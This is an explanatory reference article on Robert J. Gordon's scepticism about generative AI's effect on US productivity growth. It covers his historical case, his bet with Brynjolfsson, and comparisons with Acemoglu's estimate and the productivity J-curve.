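# Robert J. Gordon on generative AI and productivity growth since 2023

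## Gordon's case before ChatGPT and the bet with Brynjolfsson

Robert J. Gordon is an economist at Northwestern University who has studied for five decades why productivity grows faster in some periods than in others. His best-known book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), argues that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 raised American living standards more than digital technology has.

Gordon expects generative AI, software like ChatGPT that produces text and code on request, to raise productivity modestly, by much less than electricity or computers did. "It's not going to be a revolution," he said in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

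Gordon formed most of that view before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He based it on his reading of American economic history, and his remarks about AI are hard to understand without that history.

### What the growth figures measure

Labor productivity is output per hour of work. For a country, this is usually inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP) divided by total hours worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not explain. In *Productivity and progress*, a review of Gordon's book for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Modica (2017) calls TFP a catch-all measure of technological change, since it also includes better organization and anything else that lets the same inputs produce more.

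Suppose output per hour rises by 2% in a year while capital per hour (machines, buildings, software) rises by 3%, and capital earns a third of national income. The extra capital then accounts for about one percentage point of the rise. If workers' skills have not changed, the remaining point is TFP growth.

Small differences in annual productivity growth compound into large differences in output over time. A worker who produces $100 of output an hour today would produce about $127 an hour after 20 years if productivity grew 1.2% a year, and about $167 if it grew 2.6%.

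Those two rates come from Gordon's slides for a talk at the New York Fed in February 2024, where he charted growth in output per hour for the total US economy. The last column here compounds his rounded rates over each period.

| Period | Growth per year | Total rise over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–72 | 2.8% | 84% |
| 1972–95 | 1.3% | 35% |
| 1995–2005 | 2.6% | 29% |
| 2005–19 | 1.2% | 18% |
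| 2019–23 | 1.2% | 5% |

(One text slide in the same deck gives 1.3% for 1950–72. That looks like a slip. The chart contradicts it, and so does Gordon (2021), in *Productivity and Growth over the Years at BPEA*, with 2.85% a year for 1948–65 and 2.11% for 1965–70.)

Output per hour rose almost as much in the decade from 1995 as in the 23 years before it, and then growth fell back to slightly below its slow pre-1995 rate. Anyone predicting what AI will do has to address that decade, because it is the only boom that computers have produced so far.

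Gordon's use of the total economy also affects comparisons. That measure includes farms, government and households, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics' headline quarterly figures cover nonfarm business. For 2010–19, Gordon puts productivity growth in the total economy at 0.82% a year. In his bet with the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, which uses nonfarm business, he cites 1.1% for roughly the same years. Comparing a total-economy figure from one of Gordon's talks with a nonfarm headline figure will therefore show a speed-up that is partly due to the difference in coverage.

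### Why electricity outranks the computer

Gordon attributes the fast growth of the mid-twentieth century to what he calls the Great Inventions. *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (Gordon, 2018) lists electricity and everything that followed from it, such as elevators and air conditioning. It also lists the internal combustion engine, the telephone and television, plastics, antibiotics, and running water and sewers. Economic historians call this cluster the Second Industrial Revolution; the first brought steam engines and textile mills.

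Gordon's case rests partly on how widely these inventions changed daily life and work. Running water alone ended the daily hauling of pails and did much to reduce infectious disease and infant mortality. Together, the inventions affected almost every job and household, and GDP left out much of the benefit.

The other part of Gordon's argument is that these changes could happen only once. A population can move from the country to the city only once, and indoor temperature can go from varying with the seasons to being warm all year only once. Travel sped up from the horses and sailing ships of 1820 to the Boeing 707 of 1958, and as Modica notes, long-distance passengers have gone no faster since. On this view, later improvements are incremental, including the self-driving car, which still does what a car does.

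The inventions also took a long time to have their full effect on productivity. The Depression and the Second World War delayed their adoption, so firms entered the 1950s with a backlog of unused ideas, and productivity growth slowed as they used it up. Gordon thinks two well-known forecasts failed because the forecasters overlooked this backlog. In 1971 George Perry projected productivity growth of 2.9% a year for the coming decade, but actual growth was 1.43%. William Nordhaus forecast 2.1% for 1972–80, and actual growth was 1.2%. Perry had attributed the slowdown of the late 1960s mainly to the changing age and sex of the workforce and to recession, and Nordhaus to shifts between industries.

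Computers, the web and digital records make up what Gordon calls the third industrial revolution. Its effects on business began with the mainframes of the 1960s and sped up with the personal computer after 1980. Secretaries stopped retyping drafts, spreadsheets replaced mechanical calculators, and the paper catalogs in auto parts departments became searchable databases that also showed what was in stock. Output per hour surged from about 1995 as firms completed these changes.

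By then, offices had completed the switch from paper to computers. A parts department can replace its paper catalog only once, and Gordon observes that Google, Amazon and Wikipedia had all reached their present form by 2006. Computers had changed work much less in construction, mining, manufacturing and transport, where the work is physical, and in education and health care. The smartphone came later, but people use it mainly as consumers, so it did little for business output.

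Gordon concedes that the reasons the digital payoff came in this one decade in the United States "are not well understood." Western Europe also had computers, but its productivity growth dropped from 2.73% a year in 1970–96 to 1.50% in 1996–2006. This weakens his case, because it is hard to be very confident that another American burst is not coming without knowing quite why the last one came when it did.

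Gordon rejects the common objection that the slowdown is an illusion because GDP leaves out free services such as search engines and online video. Statisticians' methods have been fairly constant, he argues, so mismeasurement could explain the record only if the errors got worse after 1970, better after 1996 and worse again after 2006. He also cites a survey by the economist Chad Syverson, in which the largest plausible estimate of the missing benefit offsets 0.6 percentage points of the 1.45-point slowdown after 2006. Electric light and clean water were also worth more than people paid for them in 1920, so a fair correction would raise the earlier figures too. This seems to me the best-defended part of Gordon's case.

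Gordon argues that each new idea now does less to raise productivity, not that invention has dried up. US patents rose by 27.9% between 2006 and 2016, faster than in the decade before. He also argues that ideas have become harder to find, since keeping computer chips on their usual schedule of improvement takes 15 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. When the historian Joel Mokyr predicted that technology could change life as much in the foreseeable future as in the century and a half since the Civil War, Gordon took "foreseeable" to mean 50 years. He calculated that fitting 150 years of growth at about 2% a year into 50 years would require about 6% a year, more than double the rate in the best period in the table. Mokyr could answer that life can change a great deal without the productivity statistics showing it, as Gordon himself says about running water.

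### Robots and AI before ChatGPT

By 2014 Gordon had voiced doubts about small robots, big data and driverless vehicles. In the 2018 paper he judged AI's effect "evolutionary" rather than revolutionary. He pointed out that AI had been displacing workers for at least two decades, through voice recognition on customer-service lines and the software behind airline and hotel websites. He also described a game he called "find the robot," which he played in shops, hotels and hospitals without ever finding one.

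Gordon's fullest statement from this period is *Will Robots and AI Revolutionize Productivity Growth?* (2021), a set of slides for a conference in Tokyo on March 1. Enthusiasts were calling robots and AI a fourth industrial revolution. Gordon answered that AI was "less of a GPT than computers." GPT here stands for general-purpose technology (unlike in ChatGPT), which is economists' term for a technology that spreads to most industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. Someone who buys a computer can use it for many tasks, but every AI application needed its own data and algorithms and skilled engineers to build it, which made AI expensive to spread.

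Gordon also argued that AI could do a few tasks within an occupation but seldom the whole job, and that it performed poorly in unfamiliar situations. It could win at Go, where the rules define every option, but helping a customer with a canceled flight is a much less clearly defined problem. His main example was driverless cars. Elon Musk had promised a fully autonomous Tesla by 2017, but there was still none in 2021, because an escaped horse or snow over the lane markings could make the software fail.

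Gordon also pointed to how little was spent on AI and robots. He put total spending on AI in 2018 at $35 billion, less than half of 1% of the at least $8 trillion spent on equipment worldwide. Robots made up about 0.6% of US equipment investment. Using an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that each robot displaces three workers, he calculated that 300,000 robots had eliminated 900,000 jobs, while the US economy had added 62 million jobs since 1979. These figures are good evidence that robots and AI had done little by 2018, but weak evidence about what would come next, since any new technology starts with a small share of spending.

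On a slide headed "Will AI Replace Human Authors?", Gordon described a program with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, that had learned to write from millions of pages of text. That is the size of GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends. So Gordon was already considering a large language model 21 months before ChatGPT came out, and it did not impress him. He warned that correct grammar does not guarantee meaning and gave the example "It takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to Route 17."

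ChatGPT most weakened the claim that every application must be custom-built. One model could now draft letters, write code and summarize contracts for people with no engineering skills. Customer service also turned out to be a poor example. Marketplace cites research by Brynjolfsson in which agents became up to 34% more productive after they began using a language model.

Other parts of the Tokyo talk still held after ChatGPT's release. Gordon had counted 44% of US jobs as low-paid manual work that requires dexterity or face-to-face contact, such as cooking, cleaning and personal care, and a program that writes well cannot cook or clean. His historical argument did not depend on the state of AI in 2021.

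### The terms of the bet

The Tokyo slides also quote Brynjolfsson, who told a congressional committee in 2019 that with the right policies AI could make the next decade the best in US history. Gordon put growth rates of 4.0% a year for 1940–50 and 0.9% for 2010–20 beside the quote.

The two economists have bet on their disagreement through Long Bets, a website that records public predictions. Under the terms reproduced in McAfee's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026), Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in US private nonfarm business averages more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029, and Gordon wins otherwise. According to *The coming productivity growth* (2021), the loser gives $400 to charities chosen by the evaluator GiveWell. Brynjolfsson, who was ahead when Marketplace spoke to both men in March 2025,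 called the wager "more of a reputational bet."

Gordon's stated reason is that growth of 1.8% does not fit the historical record, and that the average in the 2010s was only 1.1%. As McAfee points out, Brynjolfsson therefore needs growth to be more than 60% faster than in the previous decade. Over the life of the bet, growth of 1.1% a year would raise output per hour by about 11%, and 1.8% would raise it by about 19%.

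Gordon himself has documented the weakness of this reasoning. Perry and Nordhaus also projected a recent average into the next decade, but the trend broke upward in 1995. Brynjolfsson can win the bet with much less than a repeat of that boom, so Gordon wins only if the 2020s do not bring even a partial revival.

Brynjolfsson gave three reasons for expecting one, which he set out at greater length with Georgios Petropoulos in *The coming productivity boom* (2021), an article for MIT Technology Review:

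- AI is a general-purpose technology, already at work in fields from retailing to drug discovery, and cloud computing puts it within reach of small firms.
- Businesses had spent years on investments that were about to pay off, a pattern Brynjolfsson calls the productivity J-curve, and the pandemic had hurried them into remote work, online selling and telemedicine.
- Heavy government spending and low interest rates would bring unemployment down and push wages up, which gives employers a reason to economize on labor.

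Gordon accepted a little of the second point. He agreed that the pandemic's push toward digital work would probably help productivity, though only slightly.

Only the first of Brynjolfsson's reasons is directly about AI, and the terms of the bet do not mention it. A tight labor market or a lasting shift to remote work could raise productivity growth above 1.8% even if generative AI contributed very little. Gordon would then owe $400 but could still be right about the technology.

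## What Gordon said about ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024

Gordon explained his view of ChatGPT in an interview and a talk within fifteen months of its release. The unSILOed Podcast released the interview, *Measuring Labor Productivity* (2023), on November 22, 2023. He gave the talk, "The Future of U.S. Productivity Growth: A Skeptical View," at the New York Fed on February 16, 2024. He divides the American workforce the same way in both, and his slides for the talk include the percentages.

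ACCF's *Dr. Robert J. Gordon*, an author page at the American Council for Capital Formation, lists an undated article called "AI's Implications for Productivity, Wages, and Employment" that probably predates ChatGPT by five years. Gordon sat on a panel of the same name at MIT in November 2017, which the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2017) attended. Someone else most likely wrote the article about that panel, since its teaser reports what "economists say," an odd way for Gordon to describe himself.

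### Three groups of workers

Gordon sorts American workers by what they produce:

- **Goods (20% of workers).** People on farms and in mines and factories make "objects with other objects," as he put it on the podcast, and hardly deal in text or images.
- **Contact services (53%).** These workers serve customers, patients or passengers, mostly in person.
- **Creative services (27%).** These workers produce text, images and similar material.

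Large language models (LLMs) like the one behind ChatGPT produce text and code, so Gordon expects them to matter mainly in creative services. He expects a "fairly minor" effect on goods production, at least compared with what automation has already done there. Even in creative services, someone has to write the prompt and check the answer, so the model saves only part of the time a task takes.

He also points out that companies were using AI long before ChatGPT. He had told the MIT panel in 2017 that AI's effect on jobs was nothing new, and that no invention in 250 years had caused mass unemployment. Whatever earlier AI did for productivity is already in the figures, and growth was slow anyway. But firms had to custom-build each earlier system, which ChatGPT doesn't require, so the older record is a poor guide to what ChatGPT will do.

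Gordon concludes that the fourth industrial revolution, of robots and AI, is less pervasive than the third, of computers and the web.

His 27% looks about right as the share of workers most affected. According to the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), AI could do 90% to 99% of the work, with minimal oversight, in jobs that make up more than a quarter of US employment. It could take over only about 1% of jobs entirely. In jobs that make up another 29% of employment, it could do some of the work, but less than half. Sorting workers by their main product hides this partial use. For example, a language model can help a nurse write up notes or a builder prepare estimates.

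The comparison with computers also supports Gordon's argument less than it seems to. By his own account, computers did little for physical work, education or health care, yet output per hour boomed from 1995 to 2005, so a technology can evidently produce a boom while doing little for much of the economy.

Gordon could reply that computers raised growth not only through their use but also because Americans made them. In *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Disappearance of Productivity Growth*, Gordon and Ryu (2026) calculate that output per hour in the US computer and electronics industry grew 18.7% a year from 1987 to 2005, after adjusting prices for quality. By 2018 imports made up 84% of the supply of those goods. Faster production of AI hardware would therefore mostly raise productivity figures in Asia.

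### What a 27% share implies

The following example is this reference's own, not Gordon's. Suppose LLMs raise output per hour in creative services by 20% over ten years and nothing else changes. With creative services weighted at 27%, output per hour in the whole economy rises by 0.27 × 20%, or 5.4%, over the decade. That adds about 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

But 27% is the group's share of workers, and its effect on national productivity depends on its share of output. Programmers earn more than cooks, which suggests that an hour of their work yields more dollars of output. If creative-services workers earn about 1.8 times as much as everyone else on average, they receive 40% of all pay. With that weight, the same 20% adds about 0.8 points a year. The 40% is an assumption, but the Penn Wharton Budget Model also weights each exposed job by its earnings.

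| Rise in creative services over ten years | Points added per year, 27% weight | Points added per year, 40% weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 |

From 1995 to 2005, output per hour grew about 1.4 percentage points a year faster than in the following period. For creative services alone to produce the same speedup, they would have to become about 55% more productive in ten years at the lower weight, or 37% at the higher one.

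The 20% guess can be compared with the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), which reviews studies of writing, customer support, programming, accounting, law and translation in which AI cut the time for a task by 15% to more than 50%. If AI cuts a third of the time from tasks that fill half the working week, output per hour rises by 20%. If it halves the time for tasks that fill two-thirds of the week, the rise is 50%. Neither gain is outlandish given those studies. So the 27% share does not by itself make the total effect small. Gordon's argument also requires the gain per creative worker to be modest, which is much harder to know.

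Productivity gains may be smaller than the studies suggest, because workers may spend the time they save on things that add nothing to output. If reports and illustrations become much cheaper and customers buy only a few more of them, creative services will also make up a smaller part of total spending and so count for less in overall productivity growth.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish technologies like the light bulb, which raise productivity once, from technologies like the dynamo, which keep growth higher for a long time. The example treats LLMs like the light bulb, with no further boost to growth after the ten years. Gordon's history tends to support this treatment, since he thinks of the computer boom as a changeover that offices could make only once.

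With either weight, the boost would not be enough on its own for Brynjolfsson to win the bet. Adding 0.5 points to the 1.1% growth of the 2010s gives 1.6%, below the 1.8% line. Adding 0.8 points gives 1.9%, but ChatGPT arrived almost three years into the bet, so average growth over the whole decade would still be below 1.8%.

### The robot paradox

Gordon uses robots, the other half of the fourth industrial revolution, as a warning about AI. Robots have spread furthest in manufacturing, where his slides show growth in output per hour falling from 4.7% a year in 1995–2005 to 0.6% in 2005–19 and 0.2% in 2019–23. He calls this the robot paradox. If robots did so little for the industry that suits them best, one might doubt enthusiasts' promises about AI.

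Gordon has since explained much of the paradox himself, with Kenneth Ryu, also of Northwestern. The most important reason Gordon and Ryu give is that there were too few robots to matter. Robots made up 1.1% of manufacturers' equipment spending in 2021, so weak demand, idle capacity and new regulations swamped whatever they contributed. (Gordon and Ryu (2026), in *Did the Import Invasion Cause the Mysterious Disappearance of Productivity Growth*, slides for a webinar that June, put the share at 4%. The published article cites a government survey for the lower figure. Both are small.)

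Carmakers, which account for a third of new industrial robots, had already automated the easy tasks. Robots weld bodies and spray paint, but they cannot yet do assembly work that needs human hands. Robots also need technicians, who are scarce in the United States. Between 2015 and 2024, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers rose from 176 to 307 in the United States and from 51 to 567 in China, which has far more science and engineering graduates.

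On this account, American manufacturing's problems came mainly from imports, which rose from 28% of domestic manufacturing output in 2000 to 45% in 2023. Output stopped growing around 2000. Falling sales reduced profits, so firms cut investment and research, which slowed innovation. Productivity still rose until 2010, partly because the least efficient plants closed, which raised the average.

The evidence linking imports to output is fairly good. Excluding computers, the industries where imports gained the most market share also tended to have the weakest output growth in 2000–10, with a correlation of -0.69. The link to productivity is weaker. Imports had only 5% of the market in petroleum products and 97% in clothing, yet productivity growth slowed more in petroleum. Gordon and Ryu say that imports explain only part of the slowdown.

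Some of the apparent collapse also comes from mismeasurement. In *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026) compared the price indexes statisticians use for manufacturers' output with those for consumer goods. The consumer indexes show less inflation in fast-changing industries, probably because they capture more quality improvement. They estimate that official figures understate TFP growth in durable goods, such as cars and machinery, by 1.4 percentage points a year.

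When Gordon and Ryu apply price corrections of this kind to output per hour, growth in 2010–23 rises from -0.3% a year to +0.7%, which removes the "disappearance". The corrections raise growth in the earlier years even more, so the slowdown gets slightly larger, from 3.6 points to 4.1.

All this makes the paradox much less useful as a warning about AI. Robots made up only 1.1% of equipment spending, so they could hardly have rescued manufacturing even if they had all worked perfectly. They seem to have helped where they did spread. Gordon and Ryu cite a study of 17 countries in which robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth between 1993 and 2007. An office can also start using a language model without rebuilding a production line. The shortage of technicians is the problem most likely to recur with AI, since firms also need people who can fit it into existing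 work.

### What else Gordon expects to slow growth

Gordon bases his forecast of slow growth partly on his view of AI. He also expects education, public debt and the green transition to hold the economy back.

For much of the twentieth century, each generation of American workers had more schooling than the one before, which raised output per hour. Gordon thinks schooling has reached a plateau and so is adding less to growth. His work with Ryu gives an example from the skilled trades. The number of two-year associate degrees did not grow between 2011 and 2022, and manufacturers in an industry survey have ranked attracting and keeping workers as their main business challenge since 2017. AI might offset some of this, because the least experienced workers gained most from using it in the studies that the International Center for Law & Economics reviewed.

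Gordon told the unSILOed Podcast that the government's budget forecasts already assume faster productivity growth than the country has had for nearly 20 years. He said there is "room for productivity growth to improve by a substantial amount" without much change in the outlook for debt. A moderate boost from AI would therefore only raise growth to the rate already forecast. He expects the debt to raise interest rates and make it harder for future governments to pay for Medicare and Social Security. Higher rates also make it more expensive for firms to invest, which lowers productivity more directly.

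The green transition takes investment that could otherwise have raised output. If a utility replaces a working coal plant with wind turbines that generate the same amount of electricity, it spends a lot of capital without raising measured output. GDP doesn't count the benefit of a more stable climate. Gordon and Ryu describe something similar in manufacturing, where carmakers and refineries diverted investment to meet fuel and pollution rules. Gordon's prediction about the green transition may be his least reliable over a long period, since wind turbines and solar panels need no fuel once they are built.

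These forces make it harder to judge Gordon's view of AI by future growth, since high interest rates could hide a large contribution from language models.

### Gordon's premises and the AI of 2026

When Gordon spoke in New York, using a language model mostly meant typing a request, reading the answer and typing another request. AI agents now plan and carry out long projects without anyone prompting each step. Live Science (September 2026), in "Why would you ruin your career?", reported that about 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. People still choose the goal, but they may do so only once per project, and the time they spend on prompts no longer limits the gain very much.

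The need to check AI's work has held up better as a limit. A computer can verify a finished mathematical proof, and the Navier–Stokes solution came in a form that allowed this, but most office work can't be checked this way. In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. "AI in Science: Early Insights", by Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026), surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. It concludes that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

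Checking a model's output would keep the gains as small as Gordon expects only if it took up most of the time that the work used to take. Suppose a lawyer needs 12 minutes to check a document that once took an hour to write. However fast the model is, the lawyer can finish at most five such documents an hour, but that is five times the old output, and the example above needed a gain of only 20%. Checking may take long enough for some work, such as an analysis that a person has to redo to find out whether it is right.

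Driverless cars are more visible evidence against Gordon's view that AI would have only a small effect on contact services. In 2021 their absence was his main example of what AI could not do. Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week, according to "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (Fortune, November 2026). They still have trouble with unusual situations, as Gordon said they would. Several drove into a construction closure on a California freeway, and Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

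Waymo's operation is also tiny so far. If a human driver gives two rides an hour in a 40-hour week, Waymo's half a million weekly rides replace about 6,000 drivers, while contact services employ roughly 85 million Americans if Gordon's 53% is right. A self-driving car also isn't mainly a language model, so Waymo is stronger evidence against his doubts about AI in general than against what he said about ChatGPT.

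Utah has a case closer to ChatGPT. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions", described a trial in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. If the trial goes well, most patients will get a prescription that no doctor has checked, which also weakens Gordon's point about checking.

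Medicine falls under contact services because doctors see patients, but doctors also take in descriptions and make decisions, and software can do some of that. Gordon is still right about physical work, which fills the whole day for millions of people in contact services, but it is no longer right to treat the whole 53% as beyond software's reach. Because the group is so large, even small gains matter. If output per hour in contact services rose by just 5% over ten years, that would add about 0.3 points a year to overall productivity growth, weighted by the group's share of workers. That is roughly half as much as a 20% rise in creative services would add.

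## Acemoglu's estimate and Brynjolfsson's J-curve compared with Gordon's view

Gordon calls AI's likely effect modest but gives no figure for it. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, estimates that AI will raise TFP by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2024.

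### How Acemoglu gets 0.66%

Acemoglu starts from Hulten's theorem. It holds that a technology's effect on national productivity is roughly the share of the economy it affects, multiplied by the average cost saving there. He needs four numbers:

1. Tasks that AI could do almost entirely make up about 20% of the economy. This comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated thousands of job tasks by how much of each one a language model could do.
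2. Within ten years, it will pay to automate only 23% of those tasks, which leaves 4.6% of the economy.
3. AI saves 27% of the labor cost of those tasks. This is the average from two early experiments, one in customer service (14%) and one in business writing (40%).
4. Labor accounts for a little over half of what the tasks cost, so the saving on total cost is about 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

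The second number, 23%, is probably the weakest. It comes from a study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, software that can do visual inspections in place of a worker. Firms usually have to custom-build vision systems but can use ChatGPT as it is, so the share of tasks worth automating with language models could be well above 23%.

Acemoglu thinks his estimate is more likely too high than too low. The experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and score. A customer-service agent soon finds out whether a problem is solved, but a manager who closes a branch may not know for years whether it was the right decision. Acemoglu expects AI to save less on such hard-to-learn tasks, because the right answer depends on context and there is no clear measure of success to learn from. Allowing for these tasks lowers his estimate to at most 0.53%.

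Acemoglu's estimate has barely changed since. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune interview from June, gives his forecast as a productivity gain of roughly 0.55% over the next decade, with about 5% of tasks automated at a profit. GDP would rise more, by 1% to 1.5%, because firms also buy more equipment when a technology is profitable. Acemoglu said that huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, and he doubts that it is near. He sees more promise in AI that lets workers do things they could not do before.

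Oddly, the figure has held steady even though its inputs describe the models of 2022 and 2023. The writing experiment used the first version of ChatGPT, while programmers now hand whole jobs such as debugging to AI agents. But better models alone would not overturn the result. If the labor saving doubled to 54%, the gain would double to about 1.3% over the decade, which is still small. A large gain would also require AI to spread to much more of the economy.

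### Where Acemoglu and Gordon differ

Gordon and Acemoglu both multiply a limited share of work by a modest saving. Gordon uses the 27% of workers in creative services. Acemoglu starts with 20% of tasks, which looks similar, but then excludes more than three-quarters of those tasks as not worth automating.

Acemoglu is much more pessimistic than Gordon, or at least more pessimistic than Gordon needs to be. Acemoglu's TFP gain of 0.66% becomes a gain of about 1% in output per hour once firms have added the extra equipment. In Gordon's scheme, creative-services workers would have to become only about 4% more productive in ten years to produce that gain. The 20% rise in the earlier example would raise output per hour across the economy by five times as much.

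Counting tasks also captures work that is hard to see in Gordon's three groups. The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that 76% of tasks in office and administrative jobs are exposed to AI. The share is 23% for doctors, nurses and health care technicians, most of whom Gordon would place in contact services. Construction, at 9%, is about as sheltered as he thinks.

The two forecasts could also be wrong for different reasons. Anyone who finds a better value for one of Acemoglu's four inputs can easily recalculate his estimate. Gordon relies on the comparison with electricity and computers, which a new study of task savings would hardly affect.

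### Why Penn Wharton's estimate is more than twice as high

The Penn Wharton Budget Model used Acemoglu's formula in September 2025 and projected that AI would raise TFP by 1.5% by 2035.

| Input | Acemoglu | Penn Wharton |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 20% | 40% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 23% |
| Saving in labor cost | 27% | 25%, rising to 40% |
| Rise in TFP | 0.66% over ten years | 1.5% by 2035 |

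Most of the difference comes from the first row. Using 40% in Acemoglu's calculation and changing nothing else gives 1.3%. Penn Wharton also expects the tools to improve and the most exposed industries to grow faster than others, though it allows for slow adoption.

The exposure doubles because Penn Wharton and Acemoglu read the same scale differently. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories and gave a score of 0.5 to tasks where AI could do 50% to 90% of the work. According to Penn Wharton, Acemoglu read the 0.5 as exactly 50% and left out the whole category because he counted only tasks where AI could do more than half the work. Penn Wharton includes these tasks at 70%, the middle of the range. If Penn Wharton is right about the scale, Acemoglu's 20% is too low by his own standard.

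Even so, 1.5% is a small gain, and both calculations use the doubtful 23%. If instead half of Penn Wharton's exposed tasks were worth automating and AI saved 54% of their labor cost, TFP would rise by nearly 6% in ten years, almost nine times Acemoglu's figure. Nobody has shown that these values are right, but they don't require AGI.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson disagrees with Gordon largely about timing. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) asked why exciting technology had coincided with slow growth. They preferred the explanation that firms need years to learn how to use a major invention over "false hopes", the explanation that the technology would never do much for the whole economy. They cited Gordon among those who expected slow growth to continue.

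They criticized projecting it forward, which is also Gordon's stated reason for taking the bet. In US data since 1948, growth in output per hour over one decade explained less than 1% of the variation in growth over the next. The warning is fair, but those years contain only about seven separate decades, too few to show that past growth can't help predict future growth.

Their J-curve describes how the delay distorts productivity statistics. A firm adopting a new technology has to retrain people and reorganize its work. The hours it spends on this count as labor, but statisticians mostly do not count the resulting know-how as output, so measured productivity is lower than actual productivity. Later the know-how helps produce ordinary goods, and measured productivity grows faster than actual productivity.

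In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers each make $100 of goods an hour. For two years, five of them redesign the work around AI instead of making goods. They then return to making goods, and the new methods let everyone make $105 of goods an hour.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning work | Measured output per hour | Output per hour including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | $100 | $100 |
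| 2 | 95 | 5 | $95 | $100 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | $95 | $100 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | $105 | $105 |

Measured productivity drops by 5%, stays there, and then jumps by about 10.5%. The real improvement is 5%, and the rest of the jump comes from five people returning to their old jobs. A boom after a slump can therefore look about twice as large as the real improvement.

The effect can be visible even for a single technology. The 2019 chapter cites an estimate that companies invested $80 billion in self-driving cars between 2014 and 2017 while selling almost none. If all of that money was spent on labor, it would have cut measured productivity growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

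In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson use share prices to estimate hidden investment across the economy. When a company's market value rises by more than its recorded investment, they attribute the difference to assets missing from its books, such as trained staff and better procedures. With these assets included, US TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. That adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between those dates. Counting hidden investment also raises growth before 2004, so it cannot explain much of the slowdown that Gordon describes. Share prices are also hard to interpret during an AI boom, because investors' overexcitement would look like hidden investment.

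### Will AI pay off faster than electricity?

Electricity is the usual example of a long delay. At least half of US factories still had no electric power in 1919, about thirty years after the modern form of alternating current came into use. Many early adopters simply replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The bigger gains came when managers gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the factory floor to suit the work.

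Brynjolfsson expects AI to be "much faster" than earlier general-purpose technologies. In a Financial Times interview carried by Today in the Markets, he said generative AI is spreading more widely, improving more quickly and prompting more related inventions than they did. Wladawsky-Berger gives the more concrete reason that electricity needed power lines, new motors and rebuilt factories, whereas generative AI is software delivered over the existing internet and cloud services.

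That removes only part of the delay. In the 2019 chapter, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that reorganizing a business typically takes longer than building up the equipment. They cite earlier research that found the benefits of a firm's computer investments peaked after about seven years. Firms installing large business software systems spent several times as much on redesigning work and training staff as on the technology.

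His best evidence for speed is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which followed 5,172 customer support agents while their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. During conversations with customers, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use, change or ignore. The staged rollout let the researchers compare people doing the same job with and without the assistant.

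Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled gained the most, while the best became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, describe early results in which the weakest fifth improved by up to 35%. New agents who had the assistant from the start were resolving about 3.4 issues an hour after five months, while those without it reached only about 2.6 after ten months. When the assistant went down, agents who had been using it still did better than those who never had, so they had evidently learned from it.

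This is strong evidence that AI can help quickly in one kind of job. But the agents used the software in their existing jobs, much as the first factories swapped one central engine for another. The study provides little evidence about how long a deeper reorganization takes.

It also found a much smaller effect than Brynjolfsson had once thought plausible. The 2019 chapter described a scenario in which AI cut the number of call-center workers by 60%, which would raise national output per hour by 1%. If agents handle 15% more issues, a company needs about 13% fewer of them for the same workload, and the national gain is about 0.2%. Newer systems that handle whole conversations without an agent could bring the reduction closer to 60%.

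Acemoglu's 27% is the average of two results, one of them from the same experiment. He and Brynjolfsson therefore agree about what happened in it but disagree about how far such gains will spread and what firms will eventually build on them.

### How to tell a delay from a disappointment

A sceptic like Gordon can reply that the J-curve fits weak growth too easily. If productivity stagnates, AI may be in the early part of the curve or it may not be very useful, and the figures look the same in both cases until a boom arrives. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that hopes for AI would prove false if growth never picked up, but that test has no deadline.

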